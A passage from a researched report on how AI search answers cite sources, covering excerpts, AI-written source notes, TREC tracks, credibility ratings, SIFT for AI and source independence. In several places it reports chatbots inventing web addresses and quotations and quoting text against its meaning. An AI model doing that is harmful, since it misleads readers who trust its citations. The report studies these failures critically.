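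The interviewees liked excerpts because they made checking easier and could expose invented claims. "It's saying exactly which part was taken from the source," one said. They wanted each source tied to a particular claim and preferred details to expand within the answer rather than appear in pop-ups.

The same interviewee had been sent to websites that didn't exist. An excerpt would prevent this only if software copied it from the page, because a model that can invent a web address can also invent a quotation. He also said that a link made it seem as if the chatbot "actually went in and did research". He valued sources both because he could check them and because they suggested the chatbot had already done the checking. These interviews recorded the reactions of eight young people to pictures, so they can help explain why someone might want excerpts but can't show how often people would read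 them.

### What an excerpt can hide

An excerpt of one or two sentences takes a few seconds to read, so checking is worthwhile even when little is at stake. Whether the excerpt reveals an error depends on which sentences the system chooses.

*Show me the evidence* included the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without ever generating the energy that went into building it. According to the evidence, the claim misrepresented a passage that distinguished between good and bad sites. A windmill on a bad site might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. An accurate quotation from the passage could therefore appear to support the claim if it covered only bad sites, or refute it if it covered good ones.

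The AI system in that experiment also took a quotation out of context. One document contained a line that began "No, a professor didn't say" and went on to describe the claim. The system picked out the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" and listed them as agreeing with the claim. Without the start of the line, the words seemed to assert what the document denied, but a program that only looked for matching text would have accepted them because they were on the page.

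A system that searches for the passage most similar to its own sentence tends to make this kind of mistake. Similarity is a sensible way to find support, but it makes the system less likely to find passages that qualify or contradict the claim. In the aspartame answer, the system could place an excerpt about the reaffirmed daily intake beside the claim that experts found no evidence of cancer. The excerpt would sound reassuring and come from the right press release, but the reader would not see the cancer agency's classification.

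Showing the sentences before and after the quoted words would have exposed the windmill error. This would not always help, because an important qualification may be several pages away. A link that opens at the passage lets a suspicious reader look further, but readers who find the excerpt convincing have little reason to click. Longer excerpts also take more time to read, and the main advantage of an excerpt is that it is quick to read.

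Warren and colleagues warn that evidence picked selectively or taken out of context could be highly persuasive. Their participants were fairly good at noticing when an explanation didn't match the documents, but the researchers suggest this may be harder with longer or more complex ones. The participants could also open the documents with one click. Someone reading an excerpt on a phone, with the full report behind a link, would find a mismatch harder to notice.

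Excerpts may also increase trust in an answer among people who don't read them. If citation numbers can make an answer more believable to people who don't read the sources, quoted text might do so too, perhaps more strongly because it looks like proof. None of these experiments compared the same answers with and without excerpts, so the size of this effect is unknown. A good test would randomly assign people to see links alone, accurate excerpts or misleading excerpts, and measure how often they accepted correct and wrong answers. If misleading excerpts increased acceptance of wrong answers more than accurate ones reduced it, the benefit of showing excerpts would depend on how often real systems choose misleading ones.

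An accurate excerpt also can't rule out post-rationalisation, because a system can quote a page accurately even if it found the page after determining its answer. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), nobody has verified the critical assumption that a cited document actually influenced the statement beside it.

Excerpts help readers least in judging whether a source is reliable, because someone reading an excerpt is still reading vertically and sees less of the page. An excerpt from the Calorie Control Council's statement would match the answer exactly but leave out the description of the council at the foot of the page. A reader could reasonably conclude that the citation was sound, much as most of the historians trusted the College of Pediatricians because of its reference list.

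Warren and colleagues removed the publishers' names from the documents in their experiment and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Participants still complained that they couldn't fully trust documents from unknown sources, and some tried to guess the sources from the formatting, the language and especially the use of statistics. One wrote about siding with the AI when the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing in the documents indicated whether the sources were respectable.

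A publisher's name would have helped those participants only if they knew something about the publisher. An AI answer about bullying could quote the phrase that Checker C stopped at, name the College of Pediatricians, and link to the exact line, but most readers would still need a source note to understand what the phrase meant.

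## Having the AI investigate its own sources

A system that has searched the web to write an answer can run a few more searches about the sources it found and put the results in a source note beside each link. To write the note on the Calorie Control Council, it could search for the council's name, ignore the council's own website, and find the Center for Public Integrity's report. Readers would then learn what lateral reading would have taught them about that source, even if they never open a link.

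Google's Chrome browser already has an "About this page" option, behind an icon next to the web address. In *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*, Mike Caulfield traces the option to a blog post he wrote in 2018. Caulfield teaches people how to check online information and wrote a book on the subject with Sam Wineburg. To use the option, a reader has to open the page and then think to click the icon, while a note inside the answer requires neither step.

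### Suggested questions and ReadProbe

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of evaluations in which research teams run their systems on the same tasks. In its 2024 Lateral Reading Track, systems had to suggest questions that a reader should investigate about a news article. The organizers reasoned that lessons in lateral reading can't easily reach the millions of people who have finished school. They imagined a "Lateral Reading Copilot" that would nudge people to check as they read.

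*READPROBE* (Zhang and Pradeep, 2023) is an earlier tool of this kind, built on OpenAI's models and the Bing search engine. A user pastes in a claim or an article of up to 2,000 words. The model writes five questions that the text leaves unanswered, each worded to make sense as a search query on its own. The tool sends each question to Bing and takes the top three results. It splits those pages into 256-word segments, picks the two segments from each page most similar to the question, and has the model write an answer of no more than 100 words with citations.

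In the demonstration, the user pastes in a post claiming that vaccines contain microchips. Two of ReadProbe's questions are about vaccines and deaths among young people, and the others are about microchips, mRNA vaccines and the future of vaccines. These are useful questions about the post's claims, but none is about its author. The tool works from pasted text, which may not include the publisher's name or web address, so it may have no source to investigate.

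Zhang and Pradeep also told the model to cite every page it received at least once. That rule could make the model cite a weak page, although it sometimes broke the rule and left out a relevant page. People in a small pilot liked the tool, but Zhang and Pradeep acknowledge that only a large study with a control group could show whether it helps people evaluate what they read.

### The DRAGUN track

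In 2025 TREC replaced the Lateral Reading Track with DRAGUN, which *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* describes as its successor. The name stands for Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke (2026), in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems that Help Readers*, explain how they ran it. They chose 30 news articles from 28 outlets, mostly about controversies of 2019 to 2021, and set two tasks:

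- **Questions.** Write ten questions that a thoughtful reader should investigate about the article, ranked by importance. Each had to be specific to the article and cover a single topic.
- **Report.** Write 250 words on what a reader should know to judge the article's trustworthiness, with up to three citations per sentence. The evidence had to come from a fixed collection of about 11 million web documents.

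Neither task asked for a verdict on whether the article was true, because the organisers wanted readers to decide for themselves.

Three TREC assessors researched each article on the open web to determine what a good report should contain. The organisers told them to investigate the publisher's reputation, the author's background and possible agenda, the main claims, and the wider context. Each assessor wrote questions with short answers and cited a web page as evidence for each answer. One assessor merged the three lists into a rubric of no more than ten questions. A question was worth four points if its answer was essential for judging the article, two if it was good to know, and one if it was nice to know.

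One of the articles was a report in *The Verge* about the games company Epic's lawsuit against Apple. Its rubric included the four-point question "What is The Verge?", with three short answers. The first was that *The Verge* is a technology news website in New York owned by Vox Media. The other two came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. They were that *The Verge* leans left but reports facts reliably, and that it had failed no fact-checks in the past five years.

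An assessor compared each report with every answer in the rubric. A report earned full credit for an answer it gave, half credit for one it gave in part, and nothing for one it omitted or contradicted. Its score was

*S* = Σ(*w* × *c*) / Σ*w*,

where *w* is the number of points a question is worth and *c* is the average credit for that question's answers. Suppose a rubric had only the *Verge* question and a one-point question. A report that fully answered the one-point question but said only where *The Verge* is based, what it covers and who owns it would score (4 × ⅓ + 1 × 1) / 5, or 0.47. It would lose more than half the marks for leaving out the outlet's reputation.

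Eight teams submitted 28 sets of reports. Assessors found that a report fully gave an answer from the rubric in 5.0% of cases, partly gave it in 7.8%, contradicted it in 0.8% and didn't address it in 86.4%. The average rubric had 18 answers, so a typical report covered two or three of them, at least in part.

The systems did better at generating questions than at writing reports. For most articles, the best questions from all the teams together covered most of the rubric, although no single system produced them all. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower report scores to the difficulty of finding evidence and fitting it into 250 words. A report with all 18 answers would have had about 14 words for each. The assessors had also searched the whole web, so some of their answers may not have been in the fixed collection.

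*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) gives one team's scores for each article. The team's reports averaged about 0.08 out of 1 and scored zero on nine of the 30 articles. The team used a small, cheap OpenAI model and ran out of time to add a planned correction step, so a current system would probably do better. Still, the team prompted the model to ask about publishers' reputation, ownership and funding, and that wasn't enough to produce the information the assessors wanted.

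The low rate of contradiction is encouraging for source notes, because a note that leaves something out usually does less harm than a false one. But the assessors checked only whether reports contained the rubric's answers, not whether the cited pages supported the reports. Nobody tested whether people who read the reports were better at judging the articles.

Zhang and colleagues also built an automatic judge so that developers could score new systems without hiring assessors. When it ranked the sets of reports, it placed about 94% of pairs in the same order as people did. On individual answers it agreed with the assessors 86.7% of the time, but a judge that always decided "not addressed" would have agreed about as often.

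### Credibility ratings

A rating is quicker to read than a note. Journalists at the company NewsGuard score news sites out of 100 for reliability and transparency, and the company treats sites below 60 as unreliable. A chatbot could display such a score beside every link to a news site.

However, many of the pages that AI answers cite are not news. Alwasiak and colleagues filtered their evidence with a dataset that combines NewsGuard's scores with several others, and trusted a page if its website scored at least 0.7 out of 1. They gave any website missing from the dataset a score of zero, so a good hospital's website that nobody had rated would have failed the test, just as a conspiracy site would. An answer that displays ratings needs to distinguish "unrated" from "unreliable".

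An AI model could fill these gaps by rating websites itself. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave the home-page text of 2,302 news sites to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, which newer models have since replaced, and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also labelled a third of the reliable ones unreliable. All three misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones.

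Loru and colleagues prompted the models for keywords to justify each rating. Keywords for reliable outlets included "neutral tone", "transparency" and "local news", while those for unreliable outlets included "sensationalism" and "conspiracy". Judging an outlet by the tone of its home page is vertical reading. It catches sites that look disreputable but can miss those that look credible. The American College of Pediatricians wrote calmly and cited journals, and the parent organization of minimumwage.com described its work as nonpartisan. The keywords also may not reflect how the models actually produced the ratings.

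The models did almost as well when given only an outlet's web address as when given its home page. On a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.85 with the home page, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. With only the address, they must have relied largely on associations from their training. Those associations may be sound for a famous newspaper, but they are of little use for a site that started last month or changed owners last year.

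Loru and colleagues then gave two of the models tools to read more pages and search the web, and had them assess 71 outlets. The models searched the web for only 20% to 23% of them. The researchers wanted to observe how the models formed their own judgements, so they told them not to look for other people's ratings or opinions of an outlet. Fact-checkers leave the page to find those opinions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would do at real lateral reading. The low search rates do show that a model with a search tool may not use it much unless the designer requires it to.

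Even an accurate rating doesn't show the reasons behind it. A reader who sees the council described as a "trade association for the sweetener industry" can tell that its claims about cancer deserve more doubt than its office address, whereas a score of 55 applies equally to both.

### When a search confirms a false story

Searching online to check a false or misleading article can make people more likely to believe it. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which US adults judged whether popular news articles were true, with or without encouragement to search online first. A panel of six professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true and which were false or misleading. The table shows how much searching changed the share of articles that people rated as true, in percentage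 points.

| Experiment | Comparison | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Different people | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. New articles | Same people, before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. The same articles, three to six months later | Same people, before and after searching | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. New articles about Covid-19 | Same people, before and after searching | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
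| 5. New articles, with searches recorded | Different people | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching made people more likely to believe what they had read, whether or not it was true. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated an article true changed theirs to "false".

Unreliable search results may explain why searching can make people more likely to believe false articles. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the first ten Google results each person saw, and Aslett and colleagues used NewsGuard's scores to identify unreliable sites among them. People who saw such sites in at least a tenth of their results were more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched, but people whose results came only from very reliable sites were not. The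 researchers didn't control who saw which results, so something else about the people or the articles could explain the difference.

Search results depended heavily on wording. When people searched for a false article's headline or web address, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of the gap arose because Google returned the article itself, but with that article excluded the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false story warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches about it that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none did when "famine" appeared without "engineered" in front. Reliable outlets had no reason to use the phrase, so it led people to sites that repeated the story. Aslett and colleagues call such gaps in reliable coverage "data voids".

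Not every study finds that searching backfires. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos before and after looking for information online, and their average credibility rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Health agencies and newspapers had covered the videos' subject heavily. But the fourth of Aslett and colleagues' experiments was also about Covid-19, so heavy coverage doesn't guarantee that searching will help.

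An AI system writes its own queries, so its designers can tell it to drop a story's distinctive phrases and search for the underlying event, and to search for the publisher separately. When Historian K searched for information about an organisation, every result came from the organisation itself, and the system would need to avoid the same mistake. Excluding the site's own address from the results helps, but it would not have been enough for minimumwage.com, because its parent, the Employment Policies Institute, had a separate website. The system would first have to find the parent's name on the "About" page, then search for the parent and exclude both sites.

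When the AI finds nothing independent about a source, the note should read "no independent information found". Using the publisher's description of itself instead would make an unknown source look as if someone had checked it.

### SIFT and its new order

Caulfield's best-known method for checking online information is SIFT, whose letters stand for four moves. He set out the original in *SIFT (The Four Moves)* (2019), and in *SIFT* he bases it on Wineburg and McGrew's research on fact-checkers. *A SIFT Rebuild (in progress)* is his draft of a version for people who search with AI. He also tested lateral reading lessons with Brodsky and other researchers.

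| SIFT | Draft "SIFT for AI" |
|---|---|
| Stop | Stop and get it in: put the claim into the AI system, without worrying about the wording |
| Investigate the source | Investigate the evidence: ask follow-up questions about the evidence |
| Find better coverage | Find better sources: ask for more suitable ones, and for information about any you don't recognise |
| Trace the original context | Track it down: open the cited pages and confirm that the answer presents them accurately |

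The fact-checkers began with the source, but the draft moves research on sources to the third step, after the user has explored the evidence. Caulfield's main reason is that the person who passes on a claim is now seldom its real source. He compares questioning a TikTok personality's credentials to chasing the postman to ask whether he knows enough about economics to vouch for a leaflet he delivered.

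Caulfield supports this with figures from his team's study of Twitter in the three days after the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. Posts on the subject from the six most popular news organisations drew 112 million views, while those from seven accounts that existed only on Twitter, almost none of which gave sources, drew 1.6 billion. Many articles that could confirm a claim are behind paywalls, and Caulfield expects that people will soon encounter most links through AI. He adds that a chatbot, unlike a search engine, can report what others have said about a claim before the user has found any new sources.

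This argument is persuasive for social media but weaker for the links in an AI answer. A chatbot that gives someone the aspartame answer is relaying what the Calorie Control Council wrote. Asking about the chatbot's qualifications in toxicology would waste time, but the council's interests still matter. Starting with the evidence could also mislead a reader about the College of Pediatricians' article, because Checker C understood its key sentence only after he knew who had written it.

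Whether to investigate the claim or its sources first matters less when software does the research. A person with five minutes has to choose where to start, but a system can investigate both before it displays anything. When readers first look at the evidence, a source note would give them the information that fact-checkers look for.

Caulfield, in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, demonstrates the second move with a post accusing Bowlero of ruining bowling leagues. He pasted the post into Google's AI Mode, which mostly restated the post's argument. He ignored that reply and asked for the evidence for and against the charge. The second reply included points in the company's defence, such as that a busy Saturday of casual play can bring in about $60,000, more than a league brings in over 36 weeks. Caulfield notes that many of the citations led to Reddit,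 and that he would trace the figure before relying on it. He says people may stop after the second move, in which case they would not know where the figure came from.

He chose this move after more than a thousand tests for a Google training course. In those tests, almost any neutral follow-up question improved the answer, even "What should a person know about this issue?" Part of the benefit may therefore come from the model working on the question for longer. If so, a product could run the second round itself and show only the result, which would help people who never ask follow-up questions.

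Caulfield graded those tests with a program he had built, and he reports no error rates or comparison with human graders. The tests also measured the quality of answers, so they can't show whether people who use the method reach better conclusions. He calls the framework an untested draft, discloses that Google funded some of the work behind it, and hopes that others will test it in classrooms. The framework is also still changing, as *Mike Caulfield /projects/* describes a version with only three moves.

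The last move, opening the cited pages, is closest to what fact-checkers do. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class in which students looked into a claim that chocolate improves memory. The AI's link led to a news site, which linked to the study. The study's highlights mentioned flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate. The students found this because a teacher had told them to open the links. Most users won't open them, so a system should follow such links itself and cite the original study.

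### Prompts that produce a whole fact-check

In March 2025 Caulfield automated more of the process with Deep Background, a prompt thousands of words long that users give to a chatbot before asking it to check something. The model looks for conflicting sources, sorts the evidence by type, and writes a report that includes an assessment of the sources. Others call it a fact-checking prompt, but Caulfield prefers "contextualization prompt" because he wants it to act like a research assistant and leave the conclusions to the user.

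He published similar instructions for the chatbot Claude that specify the report in detail. The report begins with a table of verified facts and a table of errors. The assessment of sources comes fourth, followed by a corrected summary and a verdict. Each source gets a score from 1 to 5. Official records and other primary documents can score 5, Wikipedia 3 or 4, and uncorroborated social media posts 1 or 2. State-controlled media get a warning that they are unreliable wherever their government's interests are involved.

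Like a good source note, that warning identifies the interest and the subjects it affects. The scores have the same weakness as the grid in Seo and colleagues' audit, since a document's type reveals little about its particular author. The instructions tell the model to consider possible biases, but a trade association's statement is a primary document about its own position, and a model that assesses it too hastily could score it highly.

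Caulfield says he ran the instructions on almost 1,000 examples and checked every line of the output for about 150. He found that Claude followed them well, while ChatGPT often drifted from the format and invented links. He was testing his own work, on models from early 2025. The invented links are a good reason to have software confirm that every link in a source note opens a real page.

### What AI fact-checks do to readers

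DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI's checks improved people's judgement in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 US adults 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's opinion of each, some could click to see that opinion, and some saw a fact-check written by a person. About half said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

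The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes minus the percentage of false ones. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones has a discernment of 20 points. ChatGPT's opinions lowered average discernment by 4.5 points, a change that could be due to chance. The human fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines.

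ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. When it wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in that headline rose by 9.1 points, perhaps because people took "It is possible" as encouragement.

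The comparison with human fact-checks was uneven. DeVerna wrote the human fact-checks, which were always right, while ChatGPT gave the correct verdict on 21 of 40 headlines. The researchers collected the human fact-check data a year later and told those participants only that they would see fact-checking information, whereas participants in the ChatGPT group knew the source. The study also used ChatGPT in March 2023, without web search, so it could not look up recent news. A current system would recognise many more true headlines.

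Each human fact-check gave a clear verdict and then described the publisher's reputation, with a few supporting facts. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the verdict. Testing source notes would require another group who saw only the description of the publisher.

DeVerna and colleagues found that people who chose to view ChatGPT's opinion of a false headline were much more likely to believe it than people who didn't, even when ChatGPT had correctly called it false. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the opinion misled people, since some may have already believed the headline and clicked to see whether ChatGPT agreed. The result still suggests that an optional check may not help the people who need it, which is a reason to show a source note without requiring a click.

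Even a check that works could leave people less able to judge for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 67 people judged news photographs with headlines in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed those items with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot could search the web and tried to persuade participants of the right answer. Accuracy was 21 points higher after the discussions than before them. On the new items, though, it was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, and almost all of the decline came from fake items that participants took to be real.

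This decline is weaker evidence of lost skill than it first appears. No group did the same tasks without the chatbot, so boredom could have caused it. The new items also came at the end of a 40-minute session, when people may have been tired. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Still, people didn't improve, although many said they had learned something. One participant wrote that the AI had checked multiple sources "for me, so I was fairly passive".

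Suggested questions might avoid some of this passivity. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation but better on new ones afterwards. But Rani and colleagues compared up to 21 conversational strategies, so this correlation could easily have arisen by chance. The chatbot also argued for a verdict, while a source note gives one fact and lets readers judge for themselves. It is unknown whether people who see such notes every day would lose the habit of asking who is behind a page, but most people don't have that habit now.

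### A system that vouches for itself

The same system chooses the source, writes the answer and writes the source note. If the model misread the cited page, it may also misread the article it consults about the publisher. If source notes failed as often as the citations in Seo and colleagues' audit, three in ten would make a claim about a publisher that the linked page didn't support.

If the AI describes a front group as an independent institute in a note, it gives readers a new reason to accept a misleading claim. Mislabeling an honest charity as a front group leads readers to reject good evidence and damages the charity's reputation. The company behind the chatbot may also have an interest in how sources are described, for instance if it pays some of the publishers the chatbot cites for their content.

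Showing the evidence reduces the problem. Software should copy a sentence about the publisher from an independent page into each note and link to that page. A reader who doubts the note can then follow Caulfield's advice to "get out of the LLM to check the LLM". Few readers will do so, and the notes will probably make answers more believable to those who don't, as citations do.

Someone else has to check the notes for readers who don't click. Checking notes is more feasible than checking answers, because a chatbot will cite the same publisher in thousands of answers. A company could write one note about the Calorie Control Council, have a person check it, and reuse it wherever the council appears. It could publish the notes so that outsiders can correct them, and give publishers a way to dispute notes about them. Notes on rarely cited sites would still come straight from the model, and the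 company should label them that way.

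## Source diversity and conflicting evidence

A source note describes only one page, and most AI answers cite several. Pages that agree look like stronger evidence than a single page, but whether they are depends on where each page's information came from.

Answers can differ in how many sources they cite, how independent those sources are of one another, and how much their conclusions vary. The table compares three sets of sources that an answer about aspartame might cite.

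| Sources | Pages | Independent origins | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten websites that reprint the Calorie Control Council's statement | 10 | 1 | Safe |
| Separate assessments by JECFA and the US and European food regulators | 3 | Up to 3 | Safe within a daily limit |
| The council's statement and a campaigner's page calling aspartame a poison | 2 | 2 | Safe; dangerous |

The ten reprints corroborate almost nothing because they all repeat what the council says, including any mistakes. The agreement among the three assessments is informative because each agency had a chance to notice something the others missed. But if the agencies relied on the same studies, the assessments may count as fewer than three origins. The last pair has the widest range of conclusions and the weakest evidence.

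Likewise, Checker D's second source in the Vergara task helped only if it hadn't taken David Welch's name from the first.

### The effective number of sources

Many sources are only partly independent of each other. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) discounts them with a formula that it credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

Suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, such as a safe daily intake. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two sources have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, one source's mistake gives no hint of another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same mistake. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

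σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has an error variance of σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Sources | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |

Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones, so they provide less information than three sources with a correlation of 0.1. The effective number of independent sources can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) notes that a correlation of 0.1 caps it at about ten, whether there are 100 observations or 1,000. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources provides as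 much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* also models several reports that draw on one original, each adding its own misreadings. Suppose ten journalists summarise the same press release, and their misreadings have the same variance as the press release's own errors. Half of the error variance in each story then comes from the press release, so *r* is 0.5. Averaging the ten stories removes most of the misreadings but none of the press release's errors. The average is slightly less accurate than one careful reading of the press release, which is a good reason for an answer to cite the original once instead of the ten stories.

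In practice, designers can rarely measure *r*. It describes shared errors, so agreement alone doesn't reveal it, because two accurate sources will agree when both are right. Measuring it takes many questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models on the same 1,000 such items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. A person who puts a question to several chatbots probably gets less confirmation than the number of matching answers suggests.

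Nobody has a comparable record for the pages cited in an ordinary answer. The formula is also exact only if the errors are normally distributed and every pair of sources is equally correlated. It shows roughly how quickly shared information reduces the value of extra sources, so a product should not print "1.8 independent sources" beside an answer. A system can still look for signs of dependence, such as a common owner, the same quoted expert, the same underlying study or nearly identical wording.

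### Readers count the pages

Readers often give repetition as much weight as independent confirmation. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, asked 240 US adults to read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read one article on each side. The other two read four articles predicting improvement and one predicting the opposite. In one of these groups, the four articles each cited a different expert, and in the other they all cited the same one.

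The table shows how much reading four favourable articles, rather than one on each side, raised people's confidence in the favourable view on a 100-point scale.

| Experiment | Four different sources | The same source four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |

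In each experiment, the difference between four sources and one could be due to chance. Participants were good at recognizing the experts they had read about when shown a list, so they had noticed the names. The pattern was the same among those who identified every source correctly.

Readers can reasonably be impressed when four journalists rely on one expert, since each journalist may have checked that the expert was worth quoting. Yousif and colleagues used student essays to rule out this reason for confidence. The students had no expertise, and their favourable essays all repeated the same six facts, but confidence still rose by 11 points when people read four essays that added nothing to the first.

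Yousif and colleagues also cite research on blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of the blogs studied relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research. An AI answer that cited five of these blogs would seem to have five independent sources, even though all five might rely on that same person.

In UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), researcher Connor Desai says people get better at recognising a true consensus if someone explains where the information comes from and how the original sources reached their conclusions. Naming the source evidently wasn't enough in Yousif and colleagues' experiments. An answer could instead state directly how its sources are related: "Four of these five articles rely on one economist's forecast."

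### Which sites AI search cites

Several audits have measured how heavily AI search relies on a few websites. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten Chinese and English-language AI search platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) examined four search engines. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, looked only at citations to news outlets in the Search Arena conversations that Miroyan and colleagues collected in spring 2025.

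| Audit | Share measured | Least concentrated | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Top 20 sites | DeepSeek, 20.5% | Baidu's Wenxin, 70.8% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Top 25 sites | Copilot, 15.6% | Perplexity, 31.6% |
| Yang | Top 20 news outlets | Perplexity, 28.5% | OpenAI, 67.3% |

Reuters received 22.8% of OpenAI's news citations, and the Associated Press received 12.2%. Both are news agencies whose reports other outlets republish, so an answer that cites Reuters and two newspapers may rely on only one reporter's work.

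Some platforms also favour their own company's sites. Baidu's Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from sites that Baidu owns or is closely affiliated with, almost 14 times their share on the other platforms. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% from ByteDance's sites. A separate study, *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026), found that one site accounted for 28.6% of citations in the Doubao app.

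These figures don't show how independent the sources within a single answer are. A system that cited JECFA and the European food regulator in every answer about sweeteners would look highly concentrated, yet it would give each reader two good sources. Counting websites can also understate or overstate independence. Two Reddit threads share a website but may come from people who have never met, while minimumwage.com and the Employment Policies Institute had separate addresses but the same public relations firm behind them. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) concludes that several references do not necessarily mean diverse sources.

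When citations are concentrated, an error on a heavily cited site can spread to many answers. A reader might catch it by asking a second chatbot, and the audit by Liu and colleagues gives some support for this. On average, two platforms' lists of 20 most-cited sites had only about seven in common. But Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their top ten, so the benefit depends on which two systems the reader asks.

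AI-generated pages could make sources less independent without making them look more concentrated, because similar models may repeat the same mistakes on pages with different owners. *Synthetic Sources?* rated as highly likely to be AI-generated all 62 pages it checked from one cited site, iere.org, and 61 of 520 Reddit pages.

AI search also seems to offer less variety than the search results it replaces. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same real search queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries. On every subject, the text of AI answers varied less than that of ordinary results. The answers also linked less often to little-visited websites and more often to sources with low credibility ratings.

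*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) found that when a news archive added AI answers with citations to its search page, readers as a group spread their attention more widely and also had more reading in common. But the search covered only that archive, so the result concerns the variety of topics people read about, not whether AI answers lead them to more publishers.

### Weak sources added for variety

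Citing more sites would make AI search less reliant on a few, but the extra sites may be worse. In Yang's data, OpenAI's models had the most concentrated citations and also chose the best news outlets, with 96.2% of their rated citations going to high-quality ones. Perplexity's models cited twice as many outlets as OpenAI's (1,430 against 707), and 89.7% of their rated citations went to high-quality ones.

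*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. Across factual questions, GPT-5.4 retrieved pages from 802 websites, and 77.0% of its informational sources had a high credibility rating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 5,844 websites, with 67.1% of sources rated highly credible, and a small Gemini model used 4,950, with 63.2%. The trade-off between diversity and credibility isn't strict, since Claude used more websites than Gemini and also had a larger share of highly credible sources. Ratings also favour publishers that raters have already assessed, so some of the unfamiliar sites may be more credible than these percentages suggest.

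Users don't seem to favour answers that cite better or more varied sources. Yang analysed 1,534 votes comparing two answers that both cited news, and neither the quality of the outlets nor their political leaning significantly affected which answer won. A company that wants its answers to cite such sources will have to set that goal itself.

Aral and colleagues propose diversity quotas for reliable sources. The reliability condition matters because ten health blogs could otherwise meet the quota. The quota should also count original sources rather than websites, so that ten reprints of one statement count as one source.

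### Questions that favour one side

An answer's range of conclusions also depends on how the user asks. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 US adults research a disputed policy question, such as whether to cancel student debt, and then write a short essay. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others a GPT-4 chatbot with or without references. Every system searched the same balanced collection of 47 documents on each topic.

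Sharma and colleagues measured slant as the percentage of a person's queries that favoured their existing view minus the percentage that favoured the opposite view. A supporter of federal money for sanctuary cities who asked only about its benefits would score 100. The average was 1.5 points for search engine users, 15.0 for chatbot users who saw no references, and 16.2 for chatbot users who saw them, so adding references did not make the questions more balanced.

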